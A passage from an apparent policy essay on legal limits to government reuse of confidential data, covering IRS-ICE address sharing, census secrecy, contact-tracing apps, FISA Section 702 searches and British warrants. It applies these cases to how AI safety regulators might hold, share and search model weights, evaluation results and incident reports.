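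On 7 August the IRS sent ICE 47,289 addresses. ICE had named a single employee as personally and directly engaged in all of the more than one million cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that for about 90% of the addresses it disclosed, the IRS matched only the name and taxpayer number. It checked that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, but did not compare the address with its own. In February 2026 the IRS admitted that some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address" or had no street. Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* reports that the trial judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, said an entry like "Don't Care 12345" would have worked.

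In November 2025, Judge Kollar-Kotelly stopped the IRS from sharing addresses with ICE. Her order bound only the IRS because ICE was not a party to the case. On 5 February 2026, about six months after ICE received the addresses, a federal judge in Massachusetts forbade ICE and its parent department to look at, copy or use them.

The government did win one case. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, Edwards (2026) held for the D.C. Circuit that the text of section 6103 plainly allows the IRS to disclose addresses alone if the request is valid. The IRS's older, stricter reading appeared in manuals that did not bind the courts. The limit had therefore rested for years partly on agency custom, and it ended when the IRS changed its reading.

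But in that case the judges considered only the agreement as written. On 8 September another panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order because of what the IRS had actually done. It found that the IRS had probably broken section 6103 by not requiring ICE to supply an address and by not limiting disclosure to staff working on each case. The government had argued that an officer could be "personally and directly" engaged in an investigation that starts with a broad look at agency data. The government also appealed the Massachusetts order. At an October hearing, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could expose nearly anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

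The ban's clerical requirements thus limited ICE more than its statement of purpose did. The judges could find both defects without deciding whether ICE wanted the addresses for criminal cases or for deportations, which are civil proceedings. ICE could fix the address problem by filling in the forms properly. The rule on staff is harder to get around, because no one employee can be personally engaged in a million investigations. Section 6103 sets no maximum number of disclosures, but this rule limits the number according to how many investigators an agency is willing to assign.

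The criminal penalties had a mixed effect. An official who wilfully discloses tax information can go to prison for up to five years. IRS staff refused ICE twice, and several officials quit over the agreement, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026), but nothing shows whether fear of prosecution influenced them. Treasury officials needed only one person willing to approve the request, and that approval helps everyone else argue that they did not break the law wilfully. The Justice Department, which would have to prosecute, was defending the disclosures in court. The September panel made that argument harder to use again by writing that the IRS was "now on notice twice over", as quoted in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

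Section 6103 is weakest at keeping tax information out of evidence. Under it, a court's mistake in admitting that information is not, by itself, a reason to overturn the judgment.

### The census and the Second War Powers Act

Census secrecy in the United States has far fewer exceptions. Under Title 13 of the U.S. Code, the Census Bureau may use a person's answers only for statistics, and staff who disclose them can go to prison for up to five years. No exception lets the police see them, even in a murder investigation.

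This protection survived the USA PATRIOT Act. The government used Section 215 of the act to collect phone records in bulk. In 2010 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions federal agencies normally follow, concluded that Section 215 did not cover census answers, because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to override census secrecy.

In 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Secretary of Commerce give census records to any government agency for use in the war, despite the secrecy law of the time. For decades the Census Bureau maintained that it had never handed over information about individual Japanese Americans. In 2007 the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson published archival evidence that it had. In August 1943 the Treasury asked, on behalf of the Secret Service, for information on people of Japanese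 ancestry in the Washington area. In about a week, the Bureau supplied the names and addresses of 79 people, along with details such as their age and occupation.

The disclosure was lawful under the 1942 Act, and the public learned of it 64 years later. The evidence covers Washington, and no one has proven that the Bureau also supplied names for the army's operation on the West Coast, which forced more than 100,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes.

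Seltzer and Anderson showed in earlier work that the Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for areas as small as a city block. The secrecy law covered individual answers but not totals, so the Bureau was able to start doing this before the 1942 Act. An officer who knows that eleven Japanese Americans live on a block can probably find them without their names. In 2002 and 2003, the Bureau also gave customs and homeland security officials counts of people of Arab ancestry by city and postcode. A ban that covers only information about identifiable people or companies may leave the most useful summaries unprotected.

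After 1942, no drafter can assume that a frightened legislature will keep a strong ban. An override clause can stop officials from using vague words in another statute to get around the ban, as in 2010, but the legislature can always write a clear exception. Of the six parts, only deletion still protects people once it has done so. The Census Bureau never deletes its records, because historians and genealogists may see them after 72 years.

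### Contact tracing in Australia and Singapore

During the Covid pandemic, several governments collected records of who had been near whom and promised to use them only to trace infections. Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. In January 2021 a minister told Parliament that the police could demand the app's data under the Criminal Procedure Code, and the government confirmed that they had done so in a murder investigation. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing, said he had not thought of the Code when he made the promise.

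The next month, Parliament passed a law that let police access the data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The law was stricter than the Code but looser than the promise people had relied on when they installed the app. By then the police had already used the data in a murder investigation, which made a complete ban harder to argue for.

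In Australia, the health minister restricted the use of data from the COVIDSafe app by emergency order the day before the app's release in April 2020. Parliament replaced the order with a statute within three weeks. Health officials could use the data for contact tracing, and police could use it only to investigate breaches of the restrictions. A breach carried up to five years in prison. Phones deleted their records after 21 days, and the government had to delete the central database once it retired the app. The statute also overrode any other Australian law that would allow or require a forbidden use. A later law could prevail only if it expressly said so.

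That clause overrode the kind of law that had undone Singapore's promise. In November 2020, Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security reported that intelligence agencies had incidentally collected some app data, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it.

But the government had little reason to want the data, so the ban was tested less severely than tax secrecy was. COVIDSafe worked badly and found only 17 contacts whom human tracers had missed. Check-in records from shops and bars were more useful to police, but Australians made those check-ins on separate state apps that the federal ban did not cover. In Western Australia, police obtained check-in records while investigating the murder of a motorcycle-gang leader, and the state banned this only in June 2021. A ban that defined the protected information by its content, such as records of where people had been,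 would have covered both kinds of app.

The police had a reasonable case in both countries, since most people would want them to solve a murder. The best reply is that contact tracing depends on cooperation, and people who fear the police will leave their phones at home. AI regulators similarly rely on developers to be candid, and an engineer who thinks a prosecutor may see an incident report will write it with a lawyer's help.

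### What AI regulators may pass on

AI regulators can hold information that many other parts of government would value. An intelligence agency with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. It could use evaluation results to learn which models are good at breaking into computers, and trade officials could use the same results to decide which foreign models to keep out. Spies can exploit a security flaw until someone fixes it. Incident reports can read like admissions of wrongdoing, and customer data would interest the police for the same reasons as the strikers' chat logs.

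The table compares the confidentiality rules in *Article 78* of the European Union's AI Act, in SB 53 and in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act.

| | EU, Article 78 | California, SB 53 | New York, section 1422 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default of no disclosure | Authorities must "respect the confidentiality" of what they obtain | Only against public-records requests, with internal limits on access to some reports | Much the same as California |
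| Closed list of exceptions | No | No | No |
| Inadmissibility in court | No | No | No |
| Criminal penalties for officials | None | None | None |
| Duty to delete | Once the data are no longer needed for the purpose for which the authority obtained them | None | None |
| Override of other laws | No, and it preserves duties to provide information under criminal law | No | No |

Article 78 is the strongest of the three. Besides the duty to delete, it requires authorities to request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. But it is mainly a secrecy rule, so an official who keeps a file secret can still use it for something else, and can argue for sharing it with a colleague in another ministry who will keep it secret too. Article 78 lacks the clearer rule found in EU competition law, under which the Commission may use information collected in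 an investigation only for the purpose for which it was acquired.

Article 78 would do little to keep information from the police, because its fourth paragraph leaves duties to provide information under national criminal law untouched. Its effect on intelligence services is less clear. The same paragraph preserves authorities' existing rights to exchange information, and the article lists "public and national security interests" among the interests that confidentiality should protect. A national authority could cite both provisions when it gives a model's test results to its country's intelligence service. The developer could object that the service is not assessing risk under the Act, but only if it learned of the transfer.

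Article 78 protects trade secrets and source code, so an official could not lawfully give a developer's weights to a domestic rival. It offers less protection against officials who want to use test results in a trade negotiation. Its fifth paragraph also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with foreign regulators "where necessary", if a confidentiality agreement is in place. The paragraph does not specify what the sharing must be necessary for.

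SB 53 prevents none of the three uses. It lets state officials send incident reports to the "federal government", which includes the FBI, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency. Officials may still send a report after weighing the risks. Reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, which keeps them from journalists and rivals but doesn't prevent sharing with other agencies.

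Summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models have better protection. California's sharing clause does not mention them, although New York's does, and California must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know".

Even a stricter California statute with an override clause would probably not protect the reports from a demand by Congress or a federal grand jury, because federal law prevails over state law. SB 53 protects information best by collecting little of it. An incident report need contain only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Developers do not have to send California their model weights or their customers' conversations.

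All three laws could limit their exceptions to a closed list and still let the agency do its job. The exceptions could allow it to warn the police of an imminent threat to life, warn the makers of software that a model has attacked, and share test results with other AI regulators bound by the same ban. The police could still investigate a developer with an ordinary warrant, because the ban would cover only the agency's file, not the underlying facts.

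A ban on transfers has no effect if an intelligence agency is the regulator. The National Security Agency, whose director decides which models qualify for federal pre-release review, would presumably see some of the test results without anyone passing them on. Congress would need to restrict what the agency's own staff may do with them.

### Leaving the data with the developer

An agency can also avoid holding the data at all. Germany's official pandemic warning app kept contact records on people's phones, while a private check-in app called Luca stored visits centrally in encrypted form. Federal law restricted check-in data to tracing infections. But after a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, the police obtained the details of 21 possible witnesses through Luca, with help from the local health office, which pretended there had been an infection. Prosecutors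 later apologised and admitted that they had no legal basis. The police could not have got contact records from the official app's operators this way, because the operators did not have them.

An AI safety agency can do something similar by testing a model on the developer's premises. Inspectors bring their own tests, run them on the developer's computers and leave with a short record of the date, the test and the score. They can add a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. The agency can later check that the released model is the one it tested, without having a copy.

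When police or immigration authorities develop high-risk AI systems, Article 78 of the AI Act already requires the technical documentation to stay on their premises. Inspectors may consult it or obtain a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may see it. Private developers get no equivalent protection. The law firm CMS noted that under the Commission's draft rules on evaluations, providers might have to give access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. A statute could require the Commission to use the weights where they are stored rather than take a copy.

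On-site testing has drawbacks for safety. An agency without the weights can't retest a model when someone invents a better test, unless the developer lets inspectors back in. It must trust that the developer's computers are running the right model, and the developer may copy the test questions and train the next model to pass them. After an accident, investigators need detailed logs, which the developer has an incentive to discard. Legislators can reduce this last problem by requiring developers to keep the logs. As a small example, SB 53 requires a developer that redacts part of a published safety document to keep the full version for five years.

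Other agencies can also demand files that stay with the developer. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a company's own copies of its census forms, although the Census Bureau could not have handed over the originals. Congress changed this in 1962 by making such copies immune from legal process and inadmissible without the company's consent. An AI statute would need the same protection for records that a developer keeps only because the safety agency requires them. That protection should not extend to the developer's ordinary business records, or companies could shield evidence of a crime by filing it with the regulator.

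How much information a regulator needs to keep depends on the type. It seldom needs its own copy of the weights, and it can usually check safeguards against a sample of customer conversations without taking the sample away. But it needs records of evaluation results and incident reports to compare models and notice patterns, so the law should ban reusing or sharing those records. When the regulator learns of a security flaw, it should promptly tell the developer and whoever maintains any other affected software, then delete the technical details once they have fixed the flaw. Until then, the statute should forbid the regulator to tell an intelligence agency that might prefer to leave the flaw open.

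## Limits on later use inside intelligence agencies

Rules on later use are hardest to enforce inside an intelligence agency. When the IRS gave taxpayers' addresses to ICE, judges could read the requests and see what was wrong with them. An analyst's search of a classified database leaves nothing for an outsider to read. The people whose messages come up seldom find out, so they rarely complain, and most could not prove the injury required for standing to sue. Officials are also tempted to bend the rules, because an analyst may be reprimanded for an improper search, but people may die if the agency misses a warning.

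The main American statute is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which followed revelations of political spying. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe 2004), a staff paper for the 9/11 Commission, recounts that the FBI ran covert operations against domestic groups from 1956 to 1971 and spied on politicians its director wanted to discredit. FISA set up a secret court to approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States.

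A prosecutor with a thin case has a reason to prefer a FISA order to an ordinary wiretap warrant. For a criminal wiretap, investigators must show probable cause that somebody is committing a listed crime, and they normally have to tell the target afterwards. A FISA order instead requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and the target never learns of the surveillance unless the government uses the results in a trial or similar proceeding.

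### What minimisation requires

Minimisation limits how much an agency collects about people it is not meant to be watching, how long it keeps the information, and who may search or receive it. FISA requires the Attorney General to write minimisation procedures that protect private information about Americans as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *In re Sealed Case* (2002) quotes examples from the congressional report on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. If agents tap an organisation's switchboard to hear one person, they should probably stop listening when that person is not on the line. They should destroy what they don't need, where feasible, and share the rest only with officials who need it. In practice, agents usually leave the recording running and minimise later, when they index the conversations.

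Agencies also "mask" Americans in their reports, replacing a name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". A reader in another agency can ask for the name but must show a need to know it. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). That was nearly twice the 2024 figure, but ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on attempted cyberattacks against American infrastructure.

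Minimisation, unlike census secrecy, has a large exception for evidence of crime. If agents listening for a spy hear somebody confess to an unrelated murder, they may keep the recording and give it to the police. FISA's protection against repurposing therefore depended heavily on a separate rule about why the surveillance began.

### From "the purpose" to "a significant purpose"

FISA originally required a senior official, usually the FBI director, to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign intelligence. Several courts took this to mean the *primary* purpose. They borrowed the standard from *United States v. Truong Dinh Hung* (1980), a spying case involving surveillance that predated FISA. The court in that case excluded evidence the government gathered after its investigation became primarily criminal.

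In October 2001 Congress changed "the purpose" to "a significant purpose". The government had asked for "a purpose", but Congress added "significant" because it wanted a slightly stricter test. The secret court then tried to preserve the old separation between prosecutors and intelligence officials by treating it as a minimisation rule. It barred prosecutors from recommending that intelligence officials start or expand surveillance, and it required them to invite a Justice Department office to their meetings. The government appealed against the court for the first time since its creation.

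The Court of Review reversed those restrictions in *In re Sealed Case*. It held that prosecution could be the government's main aim as long as the government had a "realistic option" of dealing with the target another way.

Suppose the FBI suspects an engineer of passing missile designs to a foreign government, and prosecutors are running the case. Under the primary purpose standard, a judge could have refused the surveillance or excluded the evidence. After 2001, the FBI could get a FISA order by certifying that it also hoped to identify the engineer's contacts or turn the engineer into a double agent. It still could not use FISA solely to punish spying that had ended, or to investigate a wholly unrelated tax fraud.

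The change replaced FISA's predominant purpose test with one close to the much weaker sole purpose test. The Court of Review also told judges to assess the purpose the senior official had certified, without asking who had started the investigation. They could question that official if they doubted that any other purpose existed. That rule would make it hard to scrutinize who wrote the Anthropic risk memo and when, as Judge Lin did.

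The Court of Review thought the 1978 statute had never restricted the government's use of foreign intelligence in prosecuting spies and terrorists. On its reading, officials had spent years obeying a limit that was not in the statute, and when Congress tried to relax that limit, it wrote a weaker one into the text.

### What the wall blocked

People called the separation between intelligence officers and prosecutors "the wall", and its critics had strong reasons to want it removed. Convicting a spy is one way to stop the spying, so an FBI officer and a prosecutor working on the same case often have the same goal. The Court of Review feared that a rule punishing them for cooperating could endanger national security.

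The wall also grew well beyond its legal basis. Grewe traces its written rules to 1994, when a Justice Department lawyer worried that courts would reject surveillance if prosecutors seemed to control it. An FBI deputy director warned agents that unauthorised contact with prosecutors was a "career stopper". The Attorney General's 1995 procedures included a duty to share relevant information with prosecutors, but officials came to read the procedures so narrowly that the Criminal Division could give the FBI no meaningful advice once anyone was considering a prosecution.

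The wall between intelligence and criminal investigations did harm even where the law did not require it. In August 2001 an FBI agent who could not pursue two of the future hijackers blamed the wall, and wrote in an email that "someday someone will die" (Associated Press 2004). But the 9/11 Commission's final report found that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules, and that criminal agents could have looked for one of the two men under an investigation they already had open.

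The wall also had not reliably kept the two sides apart. The secret court found that FBI affidavits had misdescribed what agents were sharing with prosecutors. An AI statute could cause the same trouble if it forbade safety staff to talk to the police at all. Staff would be unsure whether they could pass on a warning about a planned attack, and saying nothing would be safest for their careers. If the statute instead limited what the police may do with the warning, staff would be free to give it.

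### Searching for Americans

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a court order for each target. Instead, the government asks the secret court once a year to approve the categories of intelligence it wants and its procedures for choosing targets, minimising the results and searching them. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023.

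Foreigners write to Americans, so the databases contain Americans' messages too. An FBI agent can search for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Critics see this as repurposing, because the government justifies the collection by the foreigner abroad and then uses the results to look into someone in the United States. The FBI can search only a small part of the material, because it receives data only on targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3% of the total in 2025.

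An agent must have specific facts to support the belief that a search is reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. Many such searches are benign. ODNI's examples are finding the victims of foreign hackers and establishing that a traveller is not the terrorist with a similar name. In *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, McDaniel (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.

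The secret court's opinions show that the FBI applied the standard badly. In March 2017, the FBI ran searches using more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and systems, against the advice of its general counsel's office. In October 2018, Judge James Boasberg described the episode and held that the FBI's procedures violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, partly because agents did not have to record why they expected to find foreign intelligence.

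The violations continued, and in April 2022 Judge Rudolph Contreras called them "persistent and widespread". In 2020 the FBI had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. An analyst had also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of the identifiers used in that search had enough of a foreign connection to meet the standard.

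By then the FBI had begun to change its systems. In the summer of 2021 it stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, so agents had to choose to include it, and it required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. Over the following months it added training and required agents to write a specific reason for each search for an American and to get senior approval for sensitive searches, such as those for politicians or journalists.

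The official count of different search terms the FBI used for Americans fell steeply. The figures below come from successive ODNI reports, and each covers a year to the end of November.

| Year | Search terms | Main change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2.96 million | Section 702 data no longer included by default; lawyers approve large batches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Written reasons; senior approval for sensitive searches |
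| 2023 | 57,094 | No comparable change |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Congress writes the FBI's rules into law and adds others |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the 2024 act |

The first drop makes the new rules look more effective than they were. About 1.9 million of the searches in 2021 came from one effort to find possible victims of Russian hackers, and the FBI might have run far fewer the next year anyway. But the other searches, roughly a million, also fell by nearly 90%, which is hard to explain without the changes. The new default probably caused much of this decline, since some agents had been searching Section 702 data without meaning to.

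Counts of searches are a poor measure of misuse. According to The Record, the FBI counts a term once no matter how often it searches for it, so repeated searches for the same person don't show up. The count can also be too high, because if one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50.

Audits provide better evidence. In April 2023 Judge Contreras cited Justice Department reviews in which fewer than 2% of the FBI's searches broke the rules, and he concluded that the FBI was doing better. But he also described improper searches in 2022 for a US senator and for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

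An audit can find only the activity that a system records. In 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that a filter in one FBI system had let agents select the messages of particular people in contact with a target. The FBI had not treated this as a search, so agents had not recorded reasons for it or sought approval. A drafter who regulates "searches" should define the word to include any method of retrieving one person's information from a larger collection.

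### The 2024 act and the fight over warrants

In April 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act renewed Section 702 for two years and required the FBI to keep most of its new rules for as long as the authority lasted. A supervisor or lawyer must approve every search for information about an American in advance, and the Justice Department must audit every one within 180 days. The act also banned searches aimed solely at finding evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for material that the government must preserve or hand over in litigation. Searches under the litigation exception rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025, which ODNI attributes to changes in the number and type of cases.

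The FBI's searches fell by another 90% in the year the act passed. ODNI credits technical controls, policy and "individual caution". Caution can also stop agents from running useful searches, and the totals don't show whether the searches they stopped running were useful or improper. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) reports that supporters and critics of the law, which made 56 changes, disagreed about what the numbers showed. The number of search terms that the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used for Americans roughly doubled, from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,845 in 2024. That increase is far too small to suggest that the FBI's searches had moved to those agencies.

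The same act widened the power by adding the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025 the secret court refused the government's first application to use Section 702 for this purpose. The court wanted the NSA's and CIA's procedures to explicitly require that information about an American be necessary to foreign intelligence, not merely related to it. The government made the change, and the court approved the application in April. In this small example, judges improved a limit before any official had used the power, but they had no say over whether to add the drug trade to the definition.

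In 2024, the House of Representatives split 212 to 212 on an amendment that would have required a warrant for most searches for Americans in Section 702 data, so the amendment failed. A federal trial judge then found a similar requirement in the Constitution in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, made public in January 2025. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, had pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorism before the government told him that it had used Section 702. An appeals court had held in 2019 that the government could lawfully collect his messages with foreign targets, but that searching them later was a separate act that had to be reasonable in itself.

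Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant for its searches about Hasbajrami. But she refused to exclude the evidence, because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time, and his conviction stood. One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and in March 2025 the secret court again approved procedures that did not require a warrant.

The 2024 act was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The House rejected renewals of five years and 18 months, and Congress extended the authority by ten days. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that required written statements for FBI searches and widened criminal penalties, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate did not take up the bill (The Washington Times, 2026), and Congress instead extended the authority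 by another 45 days. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, writes that Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a political loyalist, as temporary head of ODNI. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

The surveillance continued under new one-year certifications that the secret court had approved on 17 March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire. The procedures attached to them also continue to apply. Two Senate committee chairmen asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap after the orders expire, although FISA's exclusivity clause would be an obstacle to some substitutes.

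In November supporters of Section 702 were trying to attach its renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrived. Representative Jim Himes, a Democratic supporter, predicted "a very different 702" if Congress waited until 2027, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that more than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan and repeated their demand for a warrant or other court order. Supporters of the current rules reply that a warrant requires probable cause, which the FBI will rarely have against the victim of a hack. An exception for searches meant to protect the person being searched for would answer much of that objection. The FBI already labels such searches and counted 786 in 2025.

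### British warrants and listed purposes

The United Kingdom sets more of the limits in the warrant. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that wants to intercept communications in bulk needs a warrant issued by a minister and approved by a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office. The warrant must list the "operational purposes" for which analysts may later select material to examine.

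The Act requires these purposes to be more detailed than its own broad grounds, such as national security. The heads of the intelligence services keep a central list, and a minister must approve each entry. A parliamentary committee receives the list every three months, and the prime minister reviews it every year. An analyst may examine material only if doing so is proportionate and necessary for a purpose on the warrant. Deliberately breaking the rules on selecting material is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years.

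Stating the purpose twice in this way would suit an AI statute too, but the British version has a serious drawback. Its list is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether an entry is as narrow as "attacks by a named group on British airports" or as wide as "counter-terrorism".

British law is stricter than American law about searches for people inside the country. An analyst needs a separate, targeted warrant, again approved by a commissioner, to read the content of messages by searching for somebody known to be in the British Islands. This resembles what American reformers want, but it doesn't cover data about the messages, such as who sent them and when. British agencies have worked under the rule for years, which weakens the claim that individual approval is unworkable, though they don't search on behalf of a domestic police force as large as the FBI.

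Commissioners can judge only what an agency tells them. In 2019 it emerged that MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had been keeping intercepted material without proper controls on copying and deletion, while obtaining new warrants by giving assurances that those controls were in place. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the agencies, held that MI5 had acted unlawfully for years and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate inquiries, but it did not cancel the warrants.

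### The Strasbourg minimum

The European Court of Human Rights considered the older British system in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), a case that journalists and rights groups brought after the Snowden leaks. The Court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but it required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning that states must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, including collection, the choice of search terms, examination, storage and sharing. It reasoned that the intrusion grows at each stage, because collecting messages in bulk affects any one person less than having an analyst read that person's messages.

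An independent body must authorise the interception at the outset, and others must supervise the operation and be able to review it afterwards. The British system failed for three reasons. A minister authorised the warrants without independent approval, the applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and nobody had to approve search terms linked to a particular person before they were used. The 2016 Act fixes the first defect. Its operational purposes partly fix the second, although a purpose is not the same as a category of search terms.

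For search terms linked to an individual, the Court required only prior approval inside the agency. The FBI's current rules, which require a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search, would roughly meet that standard. Judge DeArcy Hall demanded considerably more. In a separate opinion, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque objected that the Strasbourg ruling opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe.

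### Which safeguards changed behaviour

Outside audits did the least on their own. Justice Department lawyers found the FBI's violations and the secret court documented them, but agents still searched for protesters and donors after Judge Boasberg's 2018 opinion. The audits gave the court and Congress the evidence they used to demand changes. The FBI acted on those demands partly because Section 702 was up for renewal at the end of 2023.

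Approval before the search has a better record, provided the approver can refuse. The FBI's lawyers advised against the search of 70,000 identifiers in 2017, but the FBI did not need their consent and ran it anyway. Requiring a lawyer to approve large batches made it much harder to run a search like the one for 19,000 donors on the strength of one analyst's theory. It is less clear that an independent judge would do better than an agency lawyer. British commissioners refuse few warrants, which could mean that agencies apply carefully or that commissioners defer to them.

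Writing down the reason for a search takes little effort. An agent who has to do it may realize they have none, and an auditor can compare the stated reason with the facts. The FBI introduced written reasons at about the same time as its other changes, so nobody can measure their separate effect. The improper searches for the senator and the state judge in 2022 show that the requirement doesn't prevent every improper search.

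An AI safety agency could adopt all of these controls for a store of sampled chatbot conversations. Suppose an inspector wants to search it for the name of a union organiser. The search would exclude customer conversations unless the inspector selected them, and the inspector would then have to state the specific safety problem that the search should reveal. A lawyer outside the inspector's chain of command would have to approve this statement before any results appeared. If the inspector wrote "possible misuse of model", the lawyer should refuse. In an emergency the inspector could search without prior approval, but an outside auditor would receive the reason and the results the next day.

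## Keeping speech and viewpoint out of the criteria

An inspector can record a reason for using a power and get a lawyer's approval, but still be acting on a motive the law ought to forbid, such as dislike of the political views in a chatbot's answers. Legislators can rule out such motives by excluding content-based criteria, which make the use of a power depend on the content or viewpoint of speech, including a model's output.

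American courts already view these tests with suspicion. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) describes two kinds of content-based law. One explicitly singles out speech because of its topic or message. The other has neutral wording, but the government either can't justify it without referring to what the speech says or adopted it because it disagreed with the message. Courts presume that both kinds are unconstitutional and uphold them only if the government proves that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, but they apply a less demanding standard to content-neutral laws.

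Nobody yet knows how far this protects AI output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. An exclusion in an AI statute would apply however the courts settle that question.

### What a model can do, what it says and what its maker says

Suppose the chatbot from the earlier example, which called the government's defence plan a waste of money, can also guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Suppose too that its developer's chief executive has attacked the plan on television. A safety agency should be concerned only with the nerve agent guidance, but a minister looking for a pretext could try to use the chatbot's remark or the interview.

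The exclusion should cover both the model's output and the company's own speech. If it covered only the output, the minister could punish the company for the interview, much as Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The minister could still act on the chatbot's remark if the exclusion covered only the company's speech.

Even a statute that excluded both would fail if it left "capability" undefined. The minister could then object to the model's "capability to undermine public confidence in the armed forces", which is objecting to the same opinion by calling it a capability. To prevent this, the statute has to define a dangerous capability by its practical result, such as a working weapon or a disabled power station, and leave out effects on what people believe.

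### The Berman amendment and TikTok

IEEPA, the emergency law behind the 2025 tariffs, has had an exclusion for speech since 1988. The exclusion, known as the Berman amendment, bars the president from using the Act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials", with exceptions for espionage and some export controls.

The Treasury, which administers most sanctions, at first read the amendment narrowly, and in 1994 Congress extended it to information in any format. The Treasury still refused to protect unfinished works. In 2003 it told an engineering society that editing articles by Iranian authors could require a licence, and it relaxed the rule only after publishers sued. An official could revive the argument about unfinished works for AI, because a chatbot's answer does not exist until somebody asks for it.

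The amendment faced its hardest test in August 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA against the video app TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance. The Commerce Department then banned American companies from providing services such as app downloads. The government argued that it was restricting business transactions, not the videos. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia held that the videos were informational materials and that cutting off the services would indirectly restrict them. The judges blocked the bans before they took effect, as the Supreme Court later recounted.

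The exclusion therefore held even though the president had invoked national security and China. It held largely because it included the word "indirectly", since a government that wants to silence a platform seldom needs to mention what is on it.

But the amendment limits only what the president can do under IEEPA. In April 2024 Congress passed a separate statute that named TikTok and ByteDance and made it unlawful to distribute or host the app in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. The president would decide whether a sale qualified. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025, two days before the ban was due to start.

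The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and found the statute content-neutral because Congress was worried that China could collect data on 170 million American users. They noted that TikTok could not escape the ban by changing what it showed people. They stressed that their holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

The government also argued that China could secretly alter what Americans saw on the app. This argument comes much closer to judging content. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote in a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The Court avoided the issue by applying a but-for test and concluding that Congress would have passed the statute over data collection alone.

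Like any ordinary statute, the Berman amendment could not bind a later Congress. But it forced the government to make its case to legislators and to defend a public law against a constitutional challenge. That took more than three years, during which Americans kept using the app.

### One word in FISA

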